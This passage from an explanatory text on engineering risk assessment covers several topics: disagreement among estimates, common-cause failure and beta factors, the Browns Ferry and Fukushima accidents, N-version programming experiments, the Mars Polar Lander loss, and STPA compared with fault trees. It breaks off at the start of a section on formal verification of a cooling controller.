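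| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break of a 4-inch pipe | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 |
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 |
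| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 |

When two estimates differ by a factor of 20,000, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 140 or more.

The estimates for the 10-inch pipe show where such differences come from. The teams that gave a failure rate per metre of pipe had similar figures, between 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year. But one team assumed 100 metres in use for 20 hours a year and got the lowest estimate. Another assumed 800 metres in use all year, and its estimate was 3,500 times higher. The highest estimate came from a team that counted only 10 metres but added damage from outside impacts, which made up most of its total. For other accidents, the teams chose different databases, took different numbers from the same database, or disagreed about whether to include valves and flanges. A Monte Carlo simulation of the failure rates would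 not have reflected most of these differences, because the teams disagreed mainly about what to put in the model.

The teams also disagreed about how far away the gas could kill people if one of the pressurised tanks burst. One team calculated 570 metres and another 3,800 metres. This disagreement came from their models of how the gas escapes and spreads, so it adds to the uncertainty about how often accidents happen. The teams' estimates were closer for the zone where a resident's risk of death would exceed one in a million per year, with average radii from 820 to 1,676 metres.

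Lauridsen and colleagues found that the teams agreed much more closely on ranking. All six teams that calculated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident. They agreed less about the most likely one. Four of the six put the ship unloading arm first, but it came seventh of eleven by another team's figures. The remaining team instead counted how many independent failures each accident would require. It placed the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship unloading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the others' order. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers is of little use without judging how good each one is. On this evidence, calculated frequencies can support a rough ranking even when the frequencies themselves are unreliable.

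### What the estimates are good for

Rae, McDermid and Alexander (2012) argue in *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* that faith in risk estimates rests on logical reasoning, not empirical evidence, and that the available evidence shows human reasoning about risk to be highly unreliable. The cases above mostly support them. The reactor and Shuttle records can show that a figure like one in 100,000 flights is wrong, but they cannot confirm a figure such as 10⁻⁷. The ammonia teams disagreed about the same pipe, so they could not all have been right.

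Apostolakis, an MIT professor and adviser to the NRC, replies to this kind of criticism that analysts do the work to learn how a system can fail and which failures deserve attention first, rather than to produce a total. He says that responsible organisations never base a decision on the result alone, and that experienced analysts grow more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. The uncertainties exist whether or not anyone does an assessment, and without one, people often rely on beliefs they haven't examined. Before 1975, nuclear engineers thought that severe core damage was extremely unlikely and would always be catastrophic. The Reactor Safety Study gave them reasons to doubt both beliefs.

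Engineers have also changed plants because of what assessments found. Lewis and colleagues report that Rasmussen's team identified a problem with check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction, as the largest contributor to core melt in one type of reactor. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors. At an incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah, analysts found during construction that vapour from the weapons could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace. This scenario dominated the risk to workers. The builders added a vent to the airlock, and the operators limited how long anything could stay inside.

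Apostolakis also describes a risk assessment of the Shuttle's auxiliary power units that helped to set priorities. An earlier qualitative review had listed 313 ways for the units to fail and marked 106 as critical. In the risk assessment, 20 scenarios accounted for 99 percent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of them were not among the 106.

A ranking covers only what the analyst puts in the model. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2000), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, objected that American plant assessments treated reactor pressure vessels as unable to fail, although embrittlement had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to shut down. The assessments also assumed that ageing did no damage and that workers made far fewer mistakes than experience showed. If a model assumes that a vessel cannot fail, the vessel adds nothing to the calculated risk and never appears on the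 list of things to inspect. Apostolakis himself lists software failures, safety culture, and design and manufacturing errors among the things that assessments handled badly or left out.

His main safeguard is review by independent experts. But Rae, Alexander and McDermid argue in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that defences like his depend on telling good assessments from bad ones. They call this skill a black art and propose a graded scale for judging quality. A good review can find serious faults, as Lewis's group did when it found some that the study's first reviewers had missed or failed to get corrected. But the group could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low.

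How much an error in a risk estimate matters depends on the decision. The vent at Tooele removes vapour whether the true frequency of ignition is one in a hundred years or one in ten thousand, and if the analysts were wrong, the owner has wasted the price of a vent. Since 1998, the NRC has had formal guidance for using risk results when plants ask to change their licensing requirements, including requests to relax them. An owner who removes a safeguard because its calculated contribution is tiny relies on the estimate much more than one who adds a vent, and if the estimate is wrong, the plant loses protection it needed.

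## Why do safeguards counted as independent fail together?

An engineer can measure a failure probability of one in a hundred by starting a pump a few thousand times. Figures like one in a million usually come from multiplying several such measurements, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If they are not, the true probability that three such pumps all fail may be closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million.

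A fault tree handles dependence on a shared part, such as the controller that starts both pumps in the cooling system. Common-cause failures are harder to find because the shared cause is often not a part. For example, both pumps might have bearings from the same bad batch, or the same mechanic might have reassembled both incorrectly.

### The beta factor

The simplest correction, the beta-factor model, dates from the mid-1970s. It divides a component's failures into those that happen to it alone and those whose cause also disables its twin. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If each pump fails with probability Q, then

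P(both pumps fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers a shared cause that stops both pumps at once, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the pair fails with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 for independent pumps. The cooling system's total failure probability rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0013, and the machine burns out about once in 3,900 years instead of once in 17,000.

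The correction also changes which improvements are worth buying.

| Design | System total if pumps are independent | System total if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two original pumps | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| Two pumps, each ten times more reliable | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| Three original pumps | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |

The two upgrades are no longer equally good, because a third pump adds almost no protection against a cause that stops every pump. A pump of a different make in another room would help more, because fewer causes could stop both it and the others.

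### Estimating beta from a shrinking record

Idaho National Laboratory estimates common-cause figures for the NRC from reports of failures at American reactors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe the usual method, which counts events by how many components failed. For a pair of components,

α₂ = events in which both failed / all failure events

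For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.0107, so 107 of every 10,000 failure events would disable both pumps. Those events account for 214 of the 10,107 individual pump failures, which makes β about 0.02. With that β, the cooling pumps would fail together with probability 0.0003. The textbook β of 0.1 is therefore pessimistic for these pumps, but assuming independence still understates the probability of joint failure by a factor of three.

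α₂ depends heavily on the cause of the failure. It rises to 0.0347 when the laboratory counts only pump failures with an environmental cause, such as fire, vibration or debris. Utilities had complained that the general figure includes causes unrelated to the failure under review. Splitting the data by cause addresses this complaint, but it mixes records from dissimilar components, and Ma and colleagues prefer to split by component type.

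The laboratory recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, which leaves little data to split. Complete failures, in which every component of a group fails, fell from 25 to 2. This decline is good for the plants, but it makes the estimates less certain. With two complete failures in four years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average runs from one in 17 years to almost two a year. The laboratory compensates by combining the counts with a starting estimate from broader data, so the choice of starting estimate matters more as the counts shrink.

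An analyst must also decide which components could share a cause. NRC guidance suggests grouping those with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Components outside the group are modelled as independent, so if the group is too small, more data on beta cannot correct the error. Outside the nuclear industry, IEC 61508 offers a checklist on which engineers score features such as separation and diversity and then read off a value of beta. This lets them estimate beta for equipment with no failure history, but the estimate rests on judgement.

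Researchers are also trying to calculate dependence from physics. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) simulates two emergency diesel generators for 40 years in 12-hour steps, modelling one brass coupling in each generator's oil system. Vibration can crack the coupling, especially if a poor repair has left it misaligned. For this kind of failure, the simulation gave an α₂ (the fraction of failure events that involve both generators) of about 0.0023. The industry's figure for diesel generators in general is 0.0138. Uncertainty about repair quality affected the result more than uncertainty about the metal did.

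That finding could help a maintenance manager, but it barely changes the risk estimate. The coupling accounted for only one of 52 recorded generator failures, so the combined α₂ fell from 0.0138 to 0.0136. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that direct data for validating such simulations are generally unavailable. Simulation is most attractive for new reactor designs, which have no failure records, but it can cover only the causes someone has thought to simulate.

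### Browns Ferry, 1975

At about 12:20 on 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were using a candle to check for air leaks. The flame ignited temporary polyurethane foam that they had used to plug a cable opening in a wall. The wall separated the Unit 1 reactor building from the cable spreading room, which was under the control room shared by Units 1 and 2. NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) explains that the air pressure was deliberately kept higher on the cable room side, so a draft pulled the fire through the opening toward the reactor building. The workers fought the flames they could see and did not realise that the fire was spreading behind the wall.

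The designers had split each unit's electrical system into two divisions so that the plant would stay safe even if one failed completely. The fire damaged both. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it damaged about 1,600 cables, 628 of them safety-related. As the insulation burned away, bare conductors touched each other and their metal trays, which cut off control power to pumps and valves. Lights on the control panels gave false indications. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost most of its own.

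The operators lowered the pressure in the Unit 1 reactor so that a pump from the ordinary water supply could refill it. By then the water had dropped from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) maintained that adequate cooling had always been available. That may be true, but the operators cooled Unit 1 by improvising with ordinary equipment, and the two-division design was supposed to make improvising unnecessary.

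The two divisions were separate circuits, but they were too close together. The staff's evaluation mentions a 15-foot zone that contained cable trays from both. A fault tree drawn from the wiring diagrams would not show this, because wiring diagrams don't record which parts could burn together. The staff also learned that the power cables for all three fire pumps ran through a single tunnel, where one fire could have disabled the pumps needed to fight it.

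A precaution against common-cause failure made the Browns Ferry fire last longer. According to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), regulators had feared that water would short-circuit backup safety systems, so they encouraged plants to install carbon dioxide extinguishers around electrical equipment. The local fire department arrived at 1:45 p.m., but plant staff considered water too risky. They did not allow it on the reactor building fire until about 7 p.m., and the fire was out 45 minutes later.

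The NRC has since required plants to protect from fire one set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown. Permitted methods include a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours, and more than 20 feet of space free of combustible material, with fire detectors and automatic extinguishers. These rules remove a particular shared cause of failure without requiring an estimate of beta. Removing a shared cause is usually a better use of effort than measuring it, provided that someone has recognised it.

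### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast had six reactors. It had thirteen emergency diesel generators in case the grid failed, and each unit also had batteries. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off the grid supply, and the twelve diesels not under maintenance started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high swept over the site, where the ground at Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level.

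The water flooded the basements that held most of the diesels and the switchgear that distributed their power. It also wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled most of the diesels. Two air-cooled diesels on the ground floor of a separate building stayed dry, but their switchgear was in the basement and flooded, so their power could not reach the reactors. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries. Unit 3's batteries lasted more than a day, but the cores of all three reactors eventually melted.

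Only one diesel generator continued to supply power, an air-cooled one beside Unit 6. It stood on ground 3 metres higher, and its switchgear stayed dry. The operators used it to keep Units 5 and 6 safe. It survived because of how it differed from the others, including its height and cooling method.

If each diesel had failed independently with probability 0.01, the chance of losing the other eleven would have been 10⁻²². No competent analyst would defend that figure. Having many diesels gave little protection once water could reach them all. The plant's defences were also designed as if the loss of the grid and the loss of the diesels were separate events, although a large offshore earthquake could cause both.

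The remaining protection was the height of the site above the sea. The original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and in 2002 the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised its estimate to 5.7 metres. In 2008 TEPCO's trial calculations produced a wave of up to 15.7 metres, but it did not build defences against such a wave before the accident. The engineers had a formula for dependence, but they still needed a better estimate of how often the sea would reach the basements, and a decision to act on it.

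American data would not have given a good measure of this dependence either, because Idaho National Laboratory counts common-cause events separately for each reactor unit. Ma and colleagues report a concern that applying these figures across units would exaggerate the risk, since equipment in different units probably has less in common. The laboratory plans to search whole sites for shared failures of diesel generators, service-water pumps and water screens. That should help with ordinary causes, such as a maintenance error repeated at every unit, but the data will probably not include a rare tsunami before one causes an accident.

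### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Walls and distance cannot protect against a design mistake that every copy contains. Software is the extreme case. An input that triggers a defect in one copy of a program will trigger it in every other copy, so beta is essentially 1. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. The reliability its advocates expected depends on the versions failing independently.

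*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

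The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

In the published counts, an average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.4 if the versions were independent. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate of three-version systems at 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for one version. Using three versions therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17. This is a real benefit, but multiplying the probabilities as if the versions were independent would have predicted a factor of several hundred.

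Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. The specification required a check of whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer checked whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several mistakes that appeared in other versions.

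### Why some inputs defeat everyone

David Eckhardt of NASA's Langley Research Center and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. They pictured each version as a random draw from all the programs that competent programmers might write. For any input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on it. An easy input has a θ near zero, and a difficult one has a higher θ. For a random input X, the probability that one version fails is the average difficulty:

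P(one version fails) = E[θ(X)]

Now take two versions by programmers who never communicate. On a particular input x, their failures really are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

The second step rearranges the definition of variance. The squared mean is the probability of joint failure that an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. The variance measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it cannot be negative. Two versions drawn this way therefore fail together more often than independent ones would, unless every input is equally difficult.

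Suppose 1 percent of inputs are difficult, each defeating a version with probability 0.1, and the rest never cause a failure. The average version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so multiplying the two versions' failure probabilities gives a joint failure probability of 0.000001. The correct figure is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times higher. If one version fails, the input must be difficult, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

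The explanation fits what Knight and Leveson found when they examined their programs. Many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated and were in quite different parts of the code, but the same inputs triggered them.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that engineers deliberately develop in different ways. If methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, then

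P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose 1 percent of inputs are difficult for each method. If these are the same inputs, the joint failure probability is 0.0001, and if half of them overlap, it is 0.00005. If none overlap, the versions never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

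This is a good argument for making teams use different algorithms or sensors instead of just keeping the teams apart. It supports a numerical claim much less, because nobody can measure the covariance without seeing many failures, and two methods that look different may still have trouble with the same inputs. A mistake in the shared specification will make both fail. Language models have recently made extra versions easy to produce, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with them, but models may also share errors.

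### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment, arguing that its programmers were students working without a proper development method and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

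In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested independence. A NASA-led team had tested it, using 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and had also rejected independence.

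Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, because they concluded only that independence did not hold for their programs and that predictions based on it could be too optimistic. Their critics were right that an exercise with students cannot show how often versions from an aircraft manufacturer would fail together, but Knight and Leveson had not claimed that it could. An engineer who wants to multiply the versions' failure probabilities has to show that the failures are independent, and testing may never be able to show this. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability levels that life-critical software requires.

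### Digital controls in reactors

Regulators faced the problem when nuclear plants began to replace older controls with computers that ran the same program in every redundant channel. Under a policy the NRC adopted in 1993, an applicant must assume that a common-cause failure disables the digital protection system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis, which avoids the need to estimate beta for software. If the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant needs a different way to do the system's job, one that the same failure is unlikely to affect. Operators must also have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the protection computers.

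In 2023 the Commission expanded the policy to let applicants use risk information to argue that a particular common-cause failure does not matter enough to require a diverse backup. This could spare plants some expensive equipment that adds little safety. It also makes the decision depend more on estimates of how often software fails.

Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems that engineers often discuss together. The first is that redundant channels running the same faulty program can all fail at once, which a model needs something like a beta factor to represent. The second arises when one digital controller operates several pumps, so that its failure can stop them all. An ordinary fault tree can represent this, as it does for the cooling system. Good data are still lacking for the first problem. In fiscal year 2024, the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating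 records could supply figures for common-cause failures in digital equipment, and the laboratory has not finished that work.

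## What kinds of accident does a fault tree leave out?

The beta factor corrects the probability of failures that an analyst has already put in the model, but it does nothing for an accident that nobody thought to include. The true accident rate is

true rate = sum over the listed sequences + sum over the unlisted sequences

and a risk assessment calculates only the first sum. The uncertainty range around the result does not cover the second sum either. Even if every listed frequency were exactly right, the total would be only a lower bound, and nothing in the assessment shows how far it is below the truth. Risk analysts call this the completeness problem.

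Operating experience can reveal that a risk estimate is wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a lithium-ion aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The calculation must have omitted something or used a badly wrong input, but the number of failures alone cannot show which.

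Some omissions are ordinary failures, such as the rupture of a reactor vessel, which American plant assessments assumed could not happen. Analysts can add these to the tree. Accidents in which every part does what its designers intended are harder to notice, because analysts usually build a fault tree by looking for failures. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which use the engines to slow an aircraft, did not deploy. This interlock was designed to prevent their use in flight. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

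### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander turned its antenna away from Earth before entering the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. The board concluded in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the lander had probably shut down its engines 40 metres above the ground.

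Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander could tip over, so the program was meant to cut them as soon as any one leg touched the ground. It read each sensor a hundred times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. JPL reconstructed the probable sequence:

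1. At about 1,500 metres, while the lander hung from its parachute, the legs unfolded. The jolt made a sensor signal contact for a moment. In tests, these false signals lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two positive readings in a row. The program recorded a touchdown for that leg.
2. The jolt passed and the sensor correctly showed no contact, but the program kept the recorded touchdown.
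3. At 40 metres, the program checked for broken sensors by looking for any that showed contact at that moment. The sensor no longer did, so it passed.
4. The program was now free to act on a touchdown. It already had one on record, so it cut the engines.

The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4. Engineers corrected the program for the next lander by adding one line that cleared the record before each new check.

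The system requirements called for the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload steady. They also prohibited using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40 metres. The software specification included the first requirement but omitted the second. The programmers didn't know about the false signals, and the testers checked only what the specification required. A formal proof that the software met that specification could also have succeeded.

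The project had several chances to find the mistake. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the flight program running, but an error in a wiring drawing kept the sensor signals from reaching the program. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but they did not unfold the legs again. Engineers discovered the problem only when someone testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later cut out.

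The lander sent no data during its descent, so the cause is probable but not proven. The board could not rule out six other explanations, including a landing site too rough to survive. But it had engineers unfold the next lander's legs twice in Mars-like cold, and both times at least one leg produced a signal long enough to trigger the shutdown.

Leveson and Thomas present the loss as an accident in which no component failed, but the review board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented". The program satisfied its own specification but violated the system requirement behind it, so whether it "failed" depends on which document it is judged against. Either way, a failure rate for the sensors, engines or processor would not have reflected the danger.

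The accident is weaker evidence against fault trees than it seems, because a fault tree for the landing had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. JPL had more than 50 senior experts prepare it after losing another Mars spacecraft in September 1999. After the lander's builder, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software, the experts had no remaining concerns. They issued their final report two days before the landing.

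After the loss, fault-tree analysis led reviewers to a different mistake in the code. If the lander's main radio receiver failed during descent, the program was supposed to switch to the backup. But it would not start the countdown to the switch until it received a command, and no command could arrive through the failed receiver. Thomas argues in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that fault trees overlook causes such as flawed requirements. At JPL, the fault tree identified the right place to look, but the experts accepted a description of the software when they needed to examine the code or test it with a false signal.

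### A cooling failure with no broken part

The same kind of accident can happen in the cooling system from the earlier sections. Suppose the builder changes the design so that the pumps circulate water through a jacket around the machine. The temperature sensor is now in the water, near the top of the jacket, and the controller stops the pumps when the reading falls back below the limit. Some water evaporates, as the builder expected, so the staff top it up once a month.

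In a hot month, the water drops below the sensor while the pumps are running. Enough water remains to cool the machine as long as the pumps keep it moving. The sensor is now in air, which is cooler than the water, so its reading falls. The controller stops the pumps, as programmed, and the machine burns out. The sensor's reading was accurate, the pumps worked as designed, and the staff kept to their schedule.

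None of the minimal cut sets in T = V + C + A·B has occurred, so the calculated failure probability is still 0.0003 per demand. If the water drops below the sensor on one demand in a hundred, the true probability is about 0.0103. An operator who relies on the same reading would not step in, so with two demands a year the machine would burn out about once in 50 years. The earlier figure of once in 17,000 years was based on the operator catching nine cooling failures in ten. An analyst who thinks of the water level can easily add it to the tree, but examining the existing tree would not reveal that it is missing.

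### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, developed a different account of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), described in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011). In STAMP, safety depends on control. A controller, which can be a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator, sends commands to a process and receives feedback. It chooses each command using a "process model", its information about the state of the process. Accidents happen when controllers do not keep the system within its safety limits. Possible reasons include a broken part and a process model that no longer matches reality. The lander's program, for example, had recorded a touchdown while the lander was still in the air.

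System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this account into a procedure for finding hazards. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

The analyst begins by asking the people with a stake in the system which losses they want to prevent. Losses can be economic as well as physical. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists both economic loss and deaths from toxic exposure in a chemical plant example. For the cooling system, the losses are a destroyed machine and an injured person. The analyst then identifies the hazards that could lead to those losses and reverses each one to get a safety constraint. If the hazard is a hot machine with no water flowing, the constraint is that water must flow whenever the machine is hot.

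The next step is to draw a diagram of the control structure. The operator supervises the controller, the controller runs the pumps, and the pumps cool the machine. The only feedback is one temperature reading. The diagram already shows a weakness, because neither the controller nor the operator has any information about the water's level or flow.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action:

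| Type | Example for the cooling controller |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a necessary command | It does not run the pumps while the machine is hot |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | It runs the pumps while a technician has a pipe open, and hot water sprays out |
| The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It runs the pumps only after the machine has overheated |
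| The controller stops a command too soon or continues it too long | It stops running the pumps while the machine is still hot |

The last step is to find scenarios that explain each unsafe action. For example, the controller might stop the pumps while the machine is hot because its temperature limit is wrong or the reading is too low. The reading could be too low because the sensor is broken or is no longer in the water. The analyst also looks for cases in which the controller gives the right command but nothing happens, such as the shut valve and the two failed pumps from the fault tree. The builder can then move the sensor back onto the machine or add a water-level alarm.

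STPA makes the water level easier to find because the analyst has to ask what could make the feedback wrong, but someone still has to think of the answer. Leveson and Thomas also acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show how close together components are or how fire spreads. A diagram of commands and feedback at Browns Ferry would probably not have shown that the cables ran side by side, and a wiring diagram did not show it either.

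### Does STPA find more than older methods?

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found, plus many more, and took less time and money. They say that in some cases the analysts did not know about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. This is a good test, because the analysts cannot work backwards from the answer. But Leveson and Thomas don't say how many such tests there were or who carried them out, and instead refer readers to talks at MIT's workshops on the method.

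Other comparisons are even less blind. Analysts at Japan's space agency tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft and found all the hazards in its fault tree, and others. After standard hazard analyses of the American missile defence system, two people spent three months on an STPA and found flaws that delayed deployment by six months. These findings were useful, but a fresh pair of analysts might also have found new problems with a second fault tree. The number of scenarios is also a poor measure, since an analyst can increase it by dividing the system more finely.

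The Electric Power Research Institute had less reason to favour STPA than STPA's developers did. It used the same criteria to assess several methods for analysing digital controls in nuclear plants, including fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, STPA and HAZOP, a structured review of how a process could deviate from its intended operation. The institute concluded that no single method was sufficient and suggested combining two existing ones rather than inventing another. Sandia National Laboratories then developed a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees. VTT, a Finnish research centre, also reviewed these four methods for nuclear control systems but compared them only briefly.

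A more convincing study would give equally trained teams the same system and the same number of hours, hide a known accident from all of them, and have outsiders judge the results. It would also need several teams for each method, because the seven ammonia teams showed how much analysts can differ even when assessing the same plant. For now, the evidence supports using STPA to look for omissions, particularly in software and procedures, but it does not show that STPA can replace a fault tree.

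STPA also does not calculate a probability. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, so an unsafe action stays on the list even if a reliable safeguard would normally prevent harm. This protects against misplaced trust in safeguards, but an owner with 300 scenarios and money to fix 20 needs some way to choose. The analyst can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss, but that ignores how likely each one is. Berger's *STPA Guide* covers the Risk Priority Number, a score for ranking problems, but such scores depend on the judgements about likelihood that STPA avoids.

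### Extending the fault tree

Risk analysts can reply that a fault tree can include human errors, wrong commands from a program and conditions such as low water, as well as broken parts. For accidents that depend on timing, analysts can add simulations that follow the system from moment to moment.

They can also convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. In a network, the water level could be high, low or empty, whereas an event in an ordinary fault tree either happens or doesn't. They can also use the network to work backwards from an accident to its likely cause. If the cooling has failed, the probability that low water was responsible is 0.01 / 0.0103, or about 97 percent.

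A driver-assistance system can work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian behind a parked van, so carmakers need to analyse hazards that involve no fault. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning hardware and software, while a newer standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise from the limits of a fault-free system. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that ISO 21448 does not prescribe a tool or quantitative method, and proposes combining fault trees with Bayesian networks.

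Dai tested the approach on a model of a self-driving car that fails to detect an object. The two conditions that contributed most were a blocked view, with a probability of 58.72 percent after updating, and bad weather, with 45.76 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because both conditions can be present at once. The figures are more precise than a model of this kind can support. The ranking is more useful, since it gives engineers a reason to test with hidden objects and in bad weather, but it covers only the conditions that Dai included in the network.

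## What does a formal proof establish about a system?

A fault tree covers only the causes that an analyst put in it, whereas a formal proof covers every case its model allows. Every such proof has the same form:

if assumptions A hold, then for every input x, model M running on x satisfies specification S

A test checks one input x. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. A proof can cover them all in one argument, just as a few lines of algebra show that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. But a test uses the real processor, compiler and wiring, whereas the theorem is only about the model M, under assumptions A.

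### Checking every state of the cooling controller

A model checker is a program that visits every state a model can reach and looks for violations of a property. If it finds one, it prints the counterexample step by step. The engineer writes only the model and the property, so this method takes the least work for small designs.

The cooling controller can be reduced to three yes-or-no variables: whether the reading is high, whether maintenance mode is on, and whether the program is commanding both pumps. Suppose the builder added maintenance mode to keep the pumps off while a technician has a pipe open. At each step the program sets the next command by this rule:

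next command = reading high AND NOT maintenance mode

The reading and the maintenance switch can change in any way between steps. The property to check is that whenever the reading is high, the program commands both pumps at the next step. Three variables give 2³ = 8 states.

| State | Reading high | Maintenance mode | Pumps commanded now | Next command, original rule | Next command, repaired rule |
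|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Off | Off |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Off | Off |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Off | Off |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Off | Off |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | On | On |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | On | On |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | **Off** | On |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Off** | On |

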